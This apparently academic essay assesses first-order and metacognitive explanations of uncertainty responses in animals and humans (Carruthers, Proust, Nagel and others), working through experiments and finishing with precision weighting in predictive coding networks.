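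Carruthers distinguishes controlling a process from representing it, and replies that the gate only controls. He and Williams do not require metacognition to involve concepts of mental states. They accept that one might think about a thought without recognising it as a thought, just as a walker can think "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape in the forest without recognising it as a bear. But the walker still represents the bear, whereas they would say that the gate does not represent the plans it holds back. In 2022 they went further and accepted a minimal, "model-free" kind of metacognition.

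Couchman and colleagues also attribute more to the gate than Carruthers did. He describes it as responding to how close two plans are in strength, which is different from assessing whether either would be correct. A monkey that wants a fig and sees two equally ripe ones at the same distance has two equally strong plans, both certain to succeed. A mechanism that assessed correctness would let the monkey take either fig, whereas the gate would stop it. This answers part of the objection, but it also exposes a weakness in the gate, since the monkey has no reason to hesitate.

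Comstock defends Carruthers by comparing the gate to the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip bends as the room warms, and someone reading the display may become conscious of the temperature, but the thermostat does not. This shows that the gate needn't be conscious, but Couchman and colleagues didn't claim that it must be. The comparison may even help their case, because just as the thermostat registers the temperature of the room, the gate would register how close two plans are, and those plans are states of the animal.

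A heavy sledge would be a better comparison for Carruthers. If two teams pull it in opposite directions, it moves only when the difference between their pulls exceeds the friction. The friction keeps it still in a close contest, and nobody would say that friction represents the contest. A gate that only held plans back could work like this. But Carruthers's gate also starts a search for information, as if a bell rang whenever the sledge was stuck and summoned a helper. It is more plausible that the bell represents the state of the contest, because it rings when the teams are evenly matched and the helper uses it to decide what to do. Carruthers can still deny that such a signal is a representation, but he then needs a theory of representation that excludes it.

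Comstock and Bauer (2018), in *Getting It Together*, accept the first-order account but argue that it takes for granted that the conflicting desires belong to one animal. A desire to press "dense" conflicts with a desire to press "sparse" only if the same animal has both. Two monkeys with one of these desires each would have no reason to freeze. Comstock and Bauer therefore add a requirement that an animal's beliefs, desires and emotions be unified. Without it, they argue, a first-order theorist who linked the brains of three animals, as some experimenters have done, could end up crediting the group with a fourth mind that has no brain. The requirement is about how the states are connected, and an animal could meet it without representing itself as a single animal, so it doesn't turn the account into one about self-representing states.

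### The same trial under risk appraisal

Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie proposed a different mechanism in 2012, which Carruthers summarises in his comment on the two concepts of metacognition. In their account, the monkey imagines pressing "dense" and holds the imagined action in working memory. On a hard trial, what it knows about the test leads it to appraise the action as unlikely to succeed. Its valuation systems then produce a negative feeling about the imagined action, which makes pressing "dense" seem like a bad idea. The same happens when it imagines pressing "sparse". Declining seems better because it leads straight to the next trial.

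Carruthers bases this on research into how people decide when they are not reasoning in words. They imagine each option and its outcome, and are guided by how they feel about that outcome. Someone choosing between two restaurants may picture the noisy one, feel put off and go to the other, without forming a belief about her feelings.

The two mechanisms treat a signal of +0.1 differently. The gate compares the two answers only with each other and produces a halt. Under risk appraisal, the monkey also compares each answer with the safe option. Suppose again that a correct answer is worth 1, an error −1 and declining 0.3. Pressing "dense" is then worth 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.1 on average, and pressing "sparse" is worth −0.1. Both are below 0.3, so the monkey presses the star without needing an extra step.

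The monkey declines at the same signals under both mechanisms only because of the payoffs in the example. If errors carry no penalty, pressing "dense" at +0.1 is worth 0.55, and the monkey should answer. If the penalty for an error is 4, pressing "dense" is worth only about 0.16 even at +0.8, and the monkey should decline. Risk appraisal gives the right result in both cases, whereas a gate based only on the chances of food gives the wrong result in both because it doesn't account for the time-out.

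Including the time-out in the strength of each plan makes matters worse for the gate. With *P* as the probability that the box is dense, and *R* and *T* as the reward and penalty, pressing "dense" is worth *PR* − (1 − *P*)*T* and pressing "sparse" is worth (1 − *P*)*R* − *PT*. The difference is

(2*P* − 1)(*R* + *T*).

A larger penalty therefore increases the difference between the plans. At +0.1, the difference is 0.2 when the penalty for an error is 1 and 0.5 when it is 4. A gate with a fixed margin of 0.3 would stop the monkey in the first case and let it answer in the second, even though a larger penalty is a reason to be more careful. The gate would need a margin that changed with the payoffs, which would make it a rough form of risk appraisal.

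The later account also covers more of the experiments. Imagining actions takes up working memory, so Carruthers can explain why an extra memory load disrupted the macaques' uncertainty responses. The account can also apply after an animal has answered. In a 2015 experiment by Beran and colleagues, chimpanzees did a memory test and then had a short time to collect any reward from a distant hopper. They went to the hopper when they had answered correctly but not when they had answered wrongly. By then there were no rival answers to compare. Carruthers and Williams suggest that a chimpanzee went if it judged that the picture it had touched was the one it had seen earlier. This judgement is about a picture, though it depends on memory.

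In Hampton's memory test, the same appraisal makes declining look better to a monkey that has forgotten the image or remembers only fragments of it. Carruthers and Williams argue that having a memory simply amounts to acting differently with it than without it.

This is more convincing than a rule about how vivid the image is. A faded memory may have lost some of its content, so a monkey that saw a red bird now remembers only something red. If two of the four test pictures are red, it can expect to fail about half the time, based on what it remembers about the picture. But a memory may also become less reliable without becoming vaguer. If a monkey saw a red flower but seems to remember a red bird, its memory is specific, and its content gives the monkey no reason to decline the test.

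### Where the estimate of risk comes from

To appraise risk, the monkey must have some idea that an action is likely to fail. Carruthers can say that this is an estimate about the world. A walker who decides that a stream is too wide to jump is judging whether she will land on the other bank. Whether she makes it depends on her legs, but she doesn't have to think about them. Similarly, a monkey might expect a time-out after pressing "dense" because the box could well be sparse.

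This works if hard boxes look ambiguous to the monkey, but less well if the monkey's perception gets worse without making the boxes look any different. In the worked example, a signal of +1 gives an 88 per cent chance that the box is dense when the standard deviation of the noise is 1. If the monkey is tired and the standard deviation rises to 2, the same signal gives a chance of only 62 per cent. Pressing "dense" is then worth about 0.24 instead of 0.76, and the monkey should decline a box it would normally answer.

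After a run of unexpected time-outs, pressing either answer might feel more dangerous to the monkey, and that would still be a first-order appraisal. But this feeling would build up slowly, so it would not help on the first few trials after the noise had changed. A monkey that adjusted at once would need a cue to the noise itself. The risk account explains how the monkey would use such a cue, but not whether the cue would be about the monkey or about the box.

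### Searching for information

The gatekeeper was supposed to stop the animal and make it look for information. Risk appraisal accounts only for the stopping. To explain the search, Carruthers and Williams appeal to curiosity and similar states, which they treat as feelings with questions as their content. A monkey that did not see which tube the food went into is in a state with the content *where the food is*. The monkey's ignorance causes this state, but the state is about the food, and it drives the monkey to look until it has a belief that answers the question.

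They find signs of such states in many animals that few people credit with metacognition. Pigeons will give up a good part of their food to find out a few seconds early whether any is coming, even though knowing doesn't affect whether it comes. Infants of about ten months who have seen a toy apparently pass through a wall will bang it on a surface when they get hold of it. If the toy seemed to hang in the air, they drop it.

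These examples make it plausible that ignorance can prompt an animal to search without the animal representing its own ignorance. They are less useful for explaining why some species search and others do not. Capuchins fail tests in which they should look before choosing, whereas macaques and apes pass. Carruthers and Williams suggest that capuchins tend to try everything quickly while macaques are more cautious. That may be true, but we would need to measure the difference in caution separately before it could explain the failures.

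### Capuchins and the cost of guessing

In the 2009 experiment, capuchins classified boxes as middling but hardly ever declined them. Couchman and colleagues used this result as evidence against any first-order account. They argued that if declining were a first-order response, animals this good at first-order tasks should have managed it. They made the same point about pigeons.

Carruthers and Ritchie answered that capuchins might care less about risk than macaques do, perhaps because the two species feed differently. A capuchin that guesses between two answers gets the reward half the time and may be content with that.

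In 2016, Beran, Perdue, Church and Smith published a test of whether risk mattered. Carruthers and Williams report that the capuchins now had to choose among six items instead of two, which reduced the chance of guessing correctly from 50 per cent to below 20, and that the monkeys began to decline trials adaptively. If an error takes away as much as a correct answer earns, a guess between two items gains nothing on average, while a guess among six loses two-thirds of a reward.

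The result counts against the gatekeeper. A capuchin with no idea of the answer has equally strong plans whether it has two or six, so a gate should stop it in both cases. Carruthers had said that only some species have the gate. If capuchins lack one, that could have explained the 2009 result, but not why they started to decline when there were six items.

Carruthers and Williams say the experiment confirmed that capuchins are less sensitive to risk than macaques. This goes too far, because comparing capuchins given two items with capuchins given six doesn't show how capuchins differ from macaques. An experimenter could test this by offering both species gambles with known odds and nothing difficult to perceive.

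The experiment also doesn't show that capuchins have only first-order states. An animal that represented its own uncertainty would still have to decide what to do about it, and might reasonably guess when its chance of being right was one in two and decline when it was one in six. The result does undermine the argument from the capuchins' earlier failure, because they could have declined all along and did so once guessing was more likely to fail. The pigeons' failure is still unexplained, unless they too care little about risk, but one could say that about any species that fails.

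### Confidence and opting out in autistic adults

The best-known human test of Carruthers's account comes from his theory of self-knowledge. He thinks people learn about their own minds mainly by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand others, which psychologists call mindreading. If he is right, people who find mindreading difficult should also be poor at judging their own uncertainty, but they should still be able to decline hard trials, since declining requires only appraising risk. He made this prediction in his comment on the two concepts of metacognition, with autism and schizophrenia as examples, and said that to his knowledge nobody had tested it.

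Couchman and colleagues argue for the reverse order, because the first mindreading animal could not have attributed wanting to another animal without understanding wanting in its own case. Carruthers and Williams offer an evolutionary argument. Humans depend so heavily on learning that natural selection should have greatly improved any metacognitive ability we inherited from monkeys, yet people judge their own knowledge rather poorly and learn to do so late. Both arguments are speculative, so a direct test is better evidence.

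Nicholson, Williams, Grainger, Lind and Carruthers carried one out in 2019. They gave autistic adults and a matched group of neurotypical adults two tasks with the same sort of material. One was an opting-out task modelled closely on the animal experiments, and in the other participants reported how confident they were. If both tasks draw on the same monitoring, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other.

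Carruthers and Williams report that the correlation between how well people opted out and how well they judged their confidence was nearly zero in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others at opting out but worse at judging their confidence. Scores on mindreading tests helped predict how well people judged their confidence, but were unrelated to how well they opted out. They conclude that opting out, in people and in monkeys, is not really metacognitive.

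Carruthers had predicted this pattern in advance. But the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a noisy score cannot correlate strongly with anything. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. If the true correlation were 0.5 and each score had a reliability of 0.3, the expected observed correlation would be only 0.15. The confidence scores must have measured something, since they were related to mindreading. The opting-out scores were related to neither of the other measures, which could mean that opting out is a separate ability or that the task measured it poorly. A poor measure could also hide a difference between the two groups.

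Carruthers and Williams concede that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition, one of which does not use mindreading, but they see little reason to believe this. They add that anyone who believes it must give up the idea that the monkeys' ability is a first step towards human self-awareness, and can no longer use people's reports about their own opting out as evidence about monkeys.

Proust already separates procedural from declarative metacognition, so finding two abilities would not surprise her. The result would be a bigger problem for her if people reporting their confidence also consult the feelings that guide opting out, because the two scores should then be related even if neither task required a concept of uncertainty. She could reply that confidence reports also depend on much else, such as people's beliefs about their own abilities, and that this can outweigh the feeling.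 Someone who thinks she is bad at visual puzzles may report low confidence in every answer and still decline only the hard ones.

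## Proust's account: monitoring one's cognition without representing it

If a bad feeling about an answer leads a monkey to decline, we need to explain what produces that feeling. Risk appraisal doesn't explain how the feeling could change immediately when the monkey's perception becomes noisier but the box looks the same. Joëlle Proust thinks the missing information comes from the activity of classifying the box. That activity runs differently when it is likely to fail, and an animal could learn to respond to the difference without representing its own mental states.

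### From processing cues to a feeling

Proust's post *How does metacognition work?* begins with someone who feels that she knows a name but can't yet retrieve it. She has started to search her memory, and she could base this feeling on properties of the search, such as how quickly candidates come to mind and how many there are. Proust cites recordings from single brain cells which suggest that rats judge their own uncertainty by similar cues, including how soon the neural activity begins, how intense it is and whether it is coherent. If the activity stays incoherent, the rat will probably fail.

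These cues are properties of the vehicle, not the content. Someone might give up on a smudged shopping note because reading it is taking too long, whatever it says. Proust builds on the psychologist Asher Koriat, who found that, whether or not the fragments they have retrieved are correct, people can have a strong feeling of knowing. A person trying to recall the capital of Australia may feel close to the answer because "S" and "two syllables" have come to mind, though both come from Sydney, which is the wrong answer. So she isn't checking the fragments against the right answer. But content may still play a part, since the fragments that come to mind so easily are themselves contents.

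An animal can use a cue only after it has learned what usually follows it. Suppose a monkey has been right nine times out of ten when its neural activity settled within 200 milliseconds, but only six times out of ten when it took 400. The monkey now sees a box, and its activity takes 400 milliseconds to settle. In Proust's account, a comparator checks this cue against the value the monkey has learned to expect from past success, and the mismatch produces a metacognitive feeling, here uncertainty. With the payoffs in the earlier example, declining is better whenever the chance of being right is below 65 per cent, so the monkey should choose the star. If the test offered a hint or a second look, the same feeling could lead the monkey to check instead.

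Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes the learning as internal reinforcement. The animal learns from the course of its own activity as well as from food and time-outs. In a simplified version of one model she cites, the animal compares its current confidence, *c*, with a running average, *m*, and then adjusts the average by a fraction α of the difference:

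new *m* = *m* + α(*c* − *m*).

If *m* is 0.8, *c* is 0.6 and α is 0.1, the difference is −0.2 and the average falls to 0.78.

The monkey can't work out when to decline from this difference alone. After a long run of hard boxes, the average might fall to 0.6. Another box with a confidence of 0.6 would then produce no mismatch, although declining would still be the better choice. Proust's full account avoids this problem because the agent also has to learn a criterion for accepting a trial, which depends on the payoffs. To apply the criterion, it needs a realistic idea of how well it does at that kind of task (calibration), and its confidence has to rise and fall with its success from trial to trial (resolution). A monkey that is right 70 per cent of the time and 70 per cent confident on every trial is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so it can't pick out the trials to decline.

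Proust thinks the comparator's output is a feeling because feelings come in degrees and are pleasant or unpleasant, which makes them suited to guiding action. She also thinks the feeling has to be conscious. A conscious feeling would let the animal weigh its chance of success against food, effort and risk on a single scale.

Hampton's criteria for metacognition exclude cues from the animal's own behaviour, such as hesitation. Proust accepts this, but argues that slowness is also a neural cue that produces a private feeling. Baker, the macaque, may have used his own slowness to decide when to decline. He might have noticed the cursor lingering, as an onlooker could, or his brain might have registered that a memory was slow to arrive. We couldn't tell which from his response times, because he would be slow in both cases.

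### How metacognition and metarepresentation differ in structure

Proust (2003), in *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?*, argued that metacognition needs only "process-reflexivity", in which a system monitors its own feedback through quantitative cues. Her 2007 paper, *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, developed this argument by comparing the structures of metacognition and metarepresentation. Of the two, in her account, only metacognition has causal contiguity, epistemic transparency and procedural reflexivity, while only metarepresentation allows open-ended recursion and free inference.

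Causal contiguity means the monitoring is causally tied to the process it monitors. A student who feels she is about to remember the date of a battle has that feeling because she is trying to remember it now. She can also think that Napoleon misremembered a date, but she has no control over what happened in Napoleon's memory.

Epistemic transparency means, roughly, that someone trying to recall a date evaluates her recall by engaging in it. She attends to the date and doesn't first have to pick out one of her mental states and classify it as a memory. To think "my sister believes it was 1815", by contrast, she has to identify a thinker and a belief, and she can do this without having any view about the date.

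In procedural reflexivity, a process produces the feedback that regulates it. The student's attempt to remember produces the signals that make her continue or give up. No state in this feedback loop needs to represent itself.

The sentence "Anna thinks that Ben thinks that I think the shop is shut" is recursive, and we could keep extending it. Feelings of uncertainty don't nest in this way. They also don't support free inference, which Proust calls inferential promiscuity. From "Anna thinks the shop is shut" and "Anna needs milk", I can infer that she may try the petrol station, because I can combine the thought about Anna with anything else I believe. A monkey's uncertainty about a box leads it to choose the star but has no wider use.

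These differences make a good case that the monkey's feeling is not a thought such as "I don't know". But seeing red represents red, even though it doesn't nest or support free inference either. The 2007 argument therefore counts against conceptual metarepresentation, but the feeling could still represent the monkey's cognition in a simpler way. Proust (2009), in *Overlooking metacognitive experience*, grants Carruthers that people may interpret themselves with the concepts they use for others, but objects that he has not ruled out metacognition that rests on experience alone. To decide whether animal metacognition does, we need to know what happens in animals' brains when they decline.

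### Confidence signals in rats and monkeys

Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go to one side or the other, depending on which was stronger. The reward came several seconds later, and while it waited the rat could give up and start a new trial. Proust reports that the rats tended to abandon trials when they were uncertain. The activity of about 20 per cent of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, predicted whether the choice had been correct.

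The rats' confidence about a given mixture differed between right and wrong answers, so they can't have been relying only on how often that mixture had brought a reward. Proust takes this to rule out explanations based on external reinforcement, and it does rule out the simplest ones.

The recordings that Kepecs and his colleagues published in 2008 contain a more striking pattern. After correct choices, the neurons signalled more confidence the easier the mixture was, but after errors they signalled less. It looks as though the rat realises that it has slipped up on an easy trial. However, the signal-strength model produces the same pattern. Suppose again that *x* has a standard deviation of 1 and the animal answers according to whether *x* is above or below zero. The average distance of *x* from zero is then as follows:

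| Distance of stimulus from boundary | After correct answers | After errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 |

For the rat to make an error on an easy stimulus, *x* has to fall far from its usual value, so in these errors it usually lands just past the boundary. The recordings are good evidence of a graded signal that varies with accuracy, but that signal could be the strength of *x*, with no comparator tracking the dynamics of the rat's processing.

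Confidence is also hard to separate from expected reward in this task, because correct choices earn the reward. Proust has two better cases. In one, which Tsujimoto and colleagues published in 2010, activity at the very front of monkeys' brains differed between correct and incorrect trials before any feedback, and did not vary with reward.

The other is a 2014 behavioural experiment by Zakrzewski and colleagues. Monkeys classified boxes as sparse or dense. They earned tokens for correct answers but lost all their saved tokens if they made an error. Before answering, a monkey could cash in its tokens, but this led to a time-out. It still had to classify the box afterwards, so cashing in did not let it avoid a hard stimulus. The monkeys mostly cashed in when they were uncertain.

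A sensible monkey with *k* tokens and a chance *p* of being right should cash in when (1 − *p*)*k* is greater than *c*, where a time-out is as bad as losing *c* tokens. If *c* = 1, it should cash in at three tokens when *p* is 0.55, but only above ten when *p* is 0.9. The monkeys seem to have combined their chance of success with what they stood to lose, as Proust says. Carruthers could say the same, since risk appraisal also combines these. The two accounts differ over where the monkey gets its estimate of *p*.

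In 2009, Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen looked for the source of that estimate. Their monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and on some trials could choose a small but guaranteed reward instead. The neurons in the parietal cortex that built up the decision also reflected how certain it was. This suggests that deciding and estimating confidence can use the same neural activity. The result fits Proust's claim that the information is already in the activity, but it is not evidence of a second mechanism that reads it.

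Komura and colleagues (2013) come closer to showing one. They recorded from the pulvinar, a visual part of the thalamus, while monkeys classified moving dots. Most of the responses there did not depend on what the monkey perceived, and they were weaker when the monkey opted out. When the experimenters silenced the pulvinar, the monkeys opted out more often but classified the dots as accurately as before. The effect was strongest near the boundary between the categories.

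So a change in the brain can alter declining without altering the answers. This agrees with the earlier finding that monkeys with an impaired prefrontal cortex can behave as if they did not know something they do know. A first-order theorist could reply that silencing the pulvinar made the monkeys more cautious. In the threshold model, moving the cutoffs from ±0.31 to ±0.5 raises declining from 24 to 38 per cent for stimuli on the boundary, but only from 3.5 to 6 per cent for stimuli at +2. The sign of *x* still determines the answers. The model therefore predicts a larger effect near the boundary as well. But it doesn't explain why most pulvinar responses were unrelated to what the monkey perceived, as one would expect if they signalled how perception was going.

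### Young children

Children offer another way to test the account, because they can decline a question long before they can explain what they know. In a 2008 study, Balcomb and Gerken gave children of about three and a half a memory test and let them skip questions. In a later test with no skipping, the children did better on the items they had accepted than on those they had skipped.

Paulus, Proust and Sodian went further in 2013 by comparing two measures of confidence on the same trials, children's ratings and where they looked. Children of three and a half learned which object went with which animal, then chose among four objects for each animal. Afterwards they rated their confidence on a row of five smileys. Their ratings were no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. The children had some signal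 of their own success that they didn't use in their reports.

Proust predicts this separation between procedural and declarative metacognition, but it doesn't show what the signal represents. A child might look at a happy face because she expects a correct answer to be well received, without any feeling about her memory.

Lyons and Ghetti had reported a different result that year. In their study of three- to five-year-olds, skipping and verbal reports followed parallel patterns, but they had first taught the children to match their feelings of uncertainty with the right words. In 2014, Bernard, Proust and Clément left out this training and found that three-year-olds still skipped adaptively in a visual test. The children's skill at skipping was unrelated to their scores on false-belief tests, which measure whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue. This suggests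 that skipping doesn't depend on the concept of belief, though, as with the autistic adults in the study by Nicholson and colleagues, a missing correlation is weak evidence if the scores are noisy.

Goupil and Kouider (2016) tested infants of 12 and 18 months, who can't report on their own minds. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, drew a curtain for a varying time, and then let the infant point to a box and search it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the experimenters could measure how long the infant persisted. Infants searched longer after pointing to the correct box, and the difference depended on the delay. In a related study, 20-month-olds asked an adult for help with choices they found difficult.

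Proust argues that the infants can't have been relying on the strength of their memory traces, because persistence would then have varied only with the delay. But traces of the same age can differ in strength, because an infant may attend well on one trial and badly on another. A stronger trace would make her more likely to point to the correct box and would also keep her searching longer. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would need to change the infant's confidence without changing her memory.

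### Carruthers and Williams's dilemma

Even if further experiments found a comparator, Carruthers and Williams would still ask whether it represents the process it monitors. They accept that metacognition could be nonconceptual, like seeing a colour without having a word for it, but point out that seeing a colour is still representing it. If the comparator represents the animal's cognition, even nonconceptually, then Proust's procedural metacognition involves representing one's own cognition. If it doesn't, they see no reason to call it metacognition.

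They give an example of this kind of monitoring without representation. While someone reads, a part of her attention system keeps track of what she is not attending to, and shifts her attention if something important turns up. If she hears her name across the room, the system can respond to the name without representing her hearing it.

The example fits Proust's account badly, because her comparator responds to how quickly or coherently the animal processes what it hears or sees, not to the sight or sound itself. A 400-millisecond delay in classifying a box, for instance, is not a property of the box. If the comparator represents anything it monitors, the obvious candidate is the animal's own processing.

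In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues distinguish metacognitive information, which is only a correlation, from metacognitive representation. For example, a group of neurons may represent the length of a line by their average firing rate, while the spread of their rates carries information about how reliable that estimate is. According to Shea and colleagues, the spread becomes a metacognitive representation if the brain uses it to decide how much influence the estimate should have. On this view, most animals have metacognitive representations, without concepts and often without consciousness.

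Proust resists the word "metarepresentation" because she reserves it for representations of another representation's content. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, a commentary on her 2013 book, Langland-Hassan reports that she takes feelings to represent states of the person's cognitive system, and denies only that they represent the content of those states. So she seems to accept the first half of the dilemma in substance, but to define "metarepresentation" more narrowly.

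Langland-Hassan thinks this distinction between vehicle and content is unstable. Proust's model in the book has two accumulators. One gathers evidence for each answer until it reaches a threshold, and the other raises or lowers the threshold based on past success. He argues that the second accumulator can't represent neural properties as such, because something other than neurons could carry out the same computation. This is a fair objection to calling the cues neural, but a vehicle can also have computational properties, such as how many steps it takes to reach a threshold, and these would be the same in any material.

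### Which kinds of monitoring count

If one process monitoring another is enough for metacognition, then metacognition may be everywhere. The brain predicts and corrects arm movements, and Langland-Hassan objects that swatting flies and skipping rope would therefore count as metacognitive. Carruthers likewise objects that using the word so broadly trivialises it.

Proust replied in 2019 that the monitoring has to serve an informational goal. Someone about to jump a stream normally asks whether she can jump it, not whether she knows enough about it. A reader of Proust's post had raised a similar point about squinting. Proust answered that squinting is metacognitive because it aims at a clearer view, but that the pupil narrowing in bright light is not, because it protects the eye. This boundary is usable, but applying it requires knowing what a mechanism is for.

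Her other condition is that the agent can choose whether to use the feeling, which excludes the way the brain combines the senses. Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, describes how people rely more on touch and hearing as it gets dark, in almost exact proportion to how precise each sense currently is. She favours the explanation that visual noise spreads activity over more neurons, which automatically reduces the influence of vision. Nagel and Proust agree that this isn't metacognitive. Shea and colleagues would count a very similar use of variation between neurons as metacognition, so even theorists who accept nonconceptual monitoring disagree about one of its simplest forms.

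The condition also makes the case for animals harder to prove. Proust infers that they have conscious metacognitive feelings from their human-like performance, their ability to weigh certainty against reward, and the similar brain areas involved. But Shea and colleagues mention a neurological patient who adjusted to the difficulty of a task without consciously feeling any effort. If she could adjust without the feeling, an animal's adjustments are not good evidence that it has one.

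### Difficulty, uncertainty and what feelings are about

Even a conscious feeling could be about the task. Langland-Hassan takes up Josef Perner's challenge that an animal may decline a trial because it judges the trial to be *difficult*. Difficulty depends on the animal's abilities, but whether a room feels hot also depends on who is in it, and nobody calls the judgement that a room is hot metacognitive. Proust's second accumulator could equally well set the level of difficulty at which answering is worthwhile.

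The reader who raised squinting made a similar point about darkness. A parent who turns on the hall light before checking on her daughter is responding to something that limits her vision, but it is unclear what could settle whether she registers the quality of the light or the quality of her seeing. Proust replied that neuroscientists should be able to distinguish the two, because a brain that couldn't distinguish them would have no way to select between recalibrating its confidence and registering a change in the world.

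This is a better answer than pointing to opting out, since the two readings require different adjustments. Turning on the light helps if the hall is dark, but not if the person's glasses are dirty. An animal that chose the right remedy in each case would be distinguishing its own condition from that of the world, whereas one that merely slowed down whenever it couldn't see well would not.

Langland-Hassan suggests that Proust should accept the outward-looking reading. Someone who finds a question very difficult can infer that she doesn't know the answer, if she has the concept of knowing. Opting out would then be an early part of human self-knowledge, even though it is about the task. Proust doesn't accept this suggestion, because she thinks the two kinds of metacognition are separate adaptations.

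Nagel doubts that a feeling can guide thought unless the person takes it to be about one of her mental states. In an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, participants recalled either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who listed twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had found the task hard. When the experimenters said that background music was making recall difficult, the effect disappeared. The feeling of difficulty affected participants' judgement only if they thought it revealed something about them.

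But another of Nagel's examples favors Proust's account. People normally find statements more believable when they are easy to read. Christian Unkelbach reversed this with brief training in which the easy-to-read statements were false. Participants did not report noticing that the contrast of the text, which made it easier or harder to read, had affected them. The reversal also extended to statements that felt easy because participants had seen them before. Nagel compares this with a cat learning what the sound of a tin opener means. The cat doesn't need to think that the sound is about a mental state, and Proust can say that a monkey's feeling of uncertainty comes to influence its behavior in the same way.

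Nagel has a stronger argument about animals. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can keep searching, give up or ask someone, and a conscious feeling helps them choose. Monkeys have far fewer options in the experiments, so it is less clear why they would need the feeling. She cites the psychologist Nate Kornell, who thinks animals probably don't monitor certainty and may respond to their own hesitation much as we respond to a blurred image.

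### Where the dispute is verbal

Some of the disagreement is only about words. If a metarepresentation is any representation of another representation, then a feeling that represents how well the monkey's perception is working is a metarepresentation. By Proust's definition it is not, because the feeling doesn't represent what the perception means. Similarly, a comparator that represents the animal's processing would meet Carruthers's standard for metacognition, whatever Proust called it.

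Whether such a comparator exists is an empirical question, and the tired monkey from the discussion of risk appraisal illustrates the difference one could make. The monkey should now decline a box it would normally answer, although the box looks just as dense as before. If it relies on how dense boxes look and how often they have led to time-outs, it will keep answering until enough time-outs have occurred. If it has already learned what incoherent processing usually leads to, it could start declining on the first trial.

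None of the experiments so far makes this comparison. Silencing the pulvinar came closest, but it changed how often the monkeys declined, not their accuracy. The test would need to make their perception less reliable without changing how the stimuli look to them, and count only the trials before the first unexpected time-out.

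## How precision weighting works in a predictive coding network

The tired monkey would need some measure of the current noise to adjust immediately. In a predictive coding network, precision can provide that measure, and a little algebra shows how.

### Prediction errors and their weights

A predictive coding network has several layers. The lowest layer holds the incoming signal, and each layer above it predicts the activity of the layer directly below. The prediction error is the difference between the actual activity and the prediction. This error passes up to the layer that made the prediction and changes that layer's activity, and the network repeats the process until its activity settles. The network also changes the connections between its layers, but more slowly, so that later predictions start out better.

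*A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) gives an example of an animal that estimates the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The light intensity is, on average, the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3, so it predicts an intensity of 9, but the actual intensity is 2. A size of about 1.4 would explain the light perfectly, but such a small item would be unusual. If the light and the sizes both have a variance of 1, the best compromise between the light and the expected size is about 1.6. If the light had a variance of 10, the animal would give the reading less weight, and the best compromise would be about 2.1.

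Precision is the inverse of variance, so a variance of 10 is a precision of 0.1. The network multiplies each error by its precision before using it. Rao and Ballard's influential 1999 model did not include precision. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022) explain in *Predictive Coding* that precision was added when Karl Friston recast the model as a form of statistical inference. Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, paraphrase precision as "How much do I trust this information", though in the equations it is only a number that multiplies an error.

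### The equations for one variable

Suppose the network has to predict a single number, *u*. Its prediction is μ, and its error is ε = *u* − μ. The precision of the error is π, which here is a variable and not the number 3.14. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the network makes the signals it receives as probable as possible by minimising

F = ½πε² − ½ ln π,

where we have dropped the constants. The first term is a penalty for the error, and it grows with the precision. On its own it would be smallest at a precision of zero, where no error would count at all. The second term prevents this, because −½ ln π becomes very large as π approaches zero.

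To reduce F, the network changes μ and π by small steps in whichever direction makes F fall. Raising μ slightly lowers ε by the same amount, so the slope of F with respect to μ is −πε. The network therefore changes its prediction by

Δμ = ηπε,

where η is a small step size. The slope with respect to π is ½ε² − 1/(2π), so the precision changes by

Δπ = ½η(1/π − ε²).

Bogacz presents the same mathematics with the sign of F reversed, and his ε already includes the precision.

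With a step size of 0.1, an error of 4 moves the prediction by 0.4 if the precision is 1, but by only 0.08 if it is 0.2. If no other error moved μ in the opposite direction, it would reach *u* in both cases, but more slowly in the second. Precision affects the final estimate only when there is such an opposing error.

A prior expectation usually provides this opposing pull. Suppose the network expects a value of 0, with a precision of 1, and then observes 4. The observation pulls the estimate up by π(4 − μ) and the prior pulls it down by μ. They balance when

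μ = 4π/(1 + π).

If the observation has a precision of 1, the estimate settles at 2, halfway between the prior and the observation. If the precision is 0.2, it settles at about 0.67. Only the ratio of the two precisions matters, so if both were 0.2 the estimate would be 2 again.

The weighted error also controls learning. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) notes that an error with low precision affects neither the activity of the neurons nor the connections between them. This is useful because a large error in a noisy signal may be just noise, and the network should not change its predictions to fit it.

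The network that Bogacz describes encodes its estimate of precision in the strength of connections, not in any unit's activity. Each error unit inhibits itself through a connection whose strength is the variance, the inverse of precision. If the raw error is 4 and the connection's strength is 5, the unit's activity settles at 4/5, or 0.8, which is the weighted error.

### How a network learns its precision

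In the precision update, 1/π is the squared error to expect at the current precision, and ε² is the squared error that actually occurred. The precision rises after an error that is smaller than expected and falls after one that is larger. These changes cancel out over many trials when 1/π equals the average of ε². A learned precision therefore settles at the inverse of the mean squared error:

π = 1/(mean of ε²).

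Suppose the errors are 1, −1, 3 and −3. Their squares are 1, 1, 9 and 9, which average 5, so the precision settles at 0.2. F averages about 1.30 at that value, compared with 2.50 at a precision of 1 and 1.62 at a precision of 0.05.

Millidge and colleagues also say that the learned variance comes to match the variance of the prediction errors, but one of their equations uses the weighted errors. In this example the weighted errors are ±0.2 and ±0.6, so their mean square is 0.2. That equals the precision, not the variance, which is 5.

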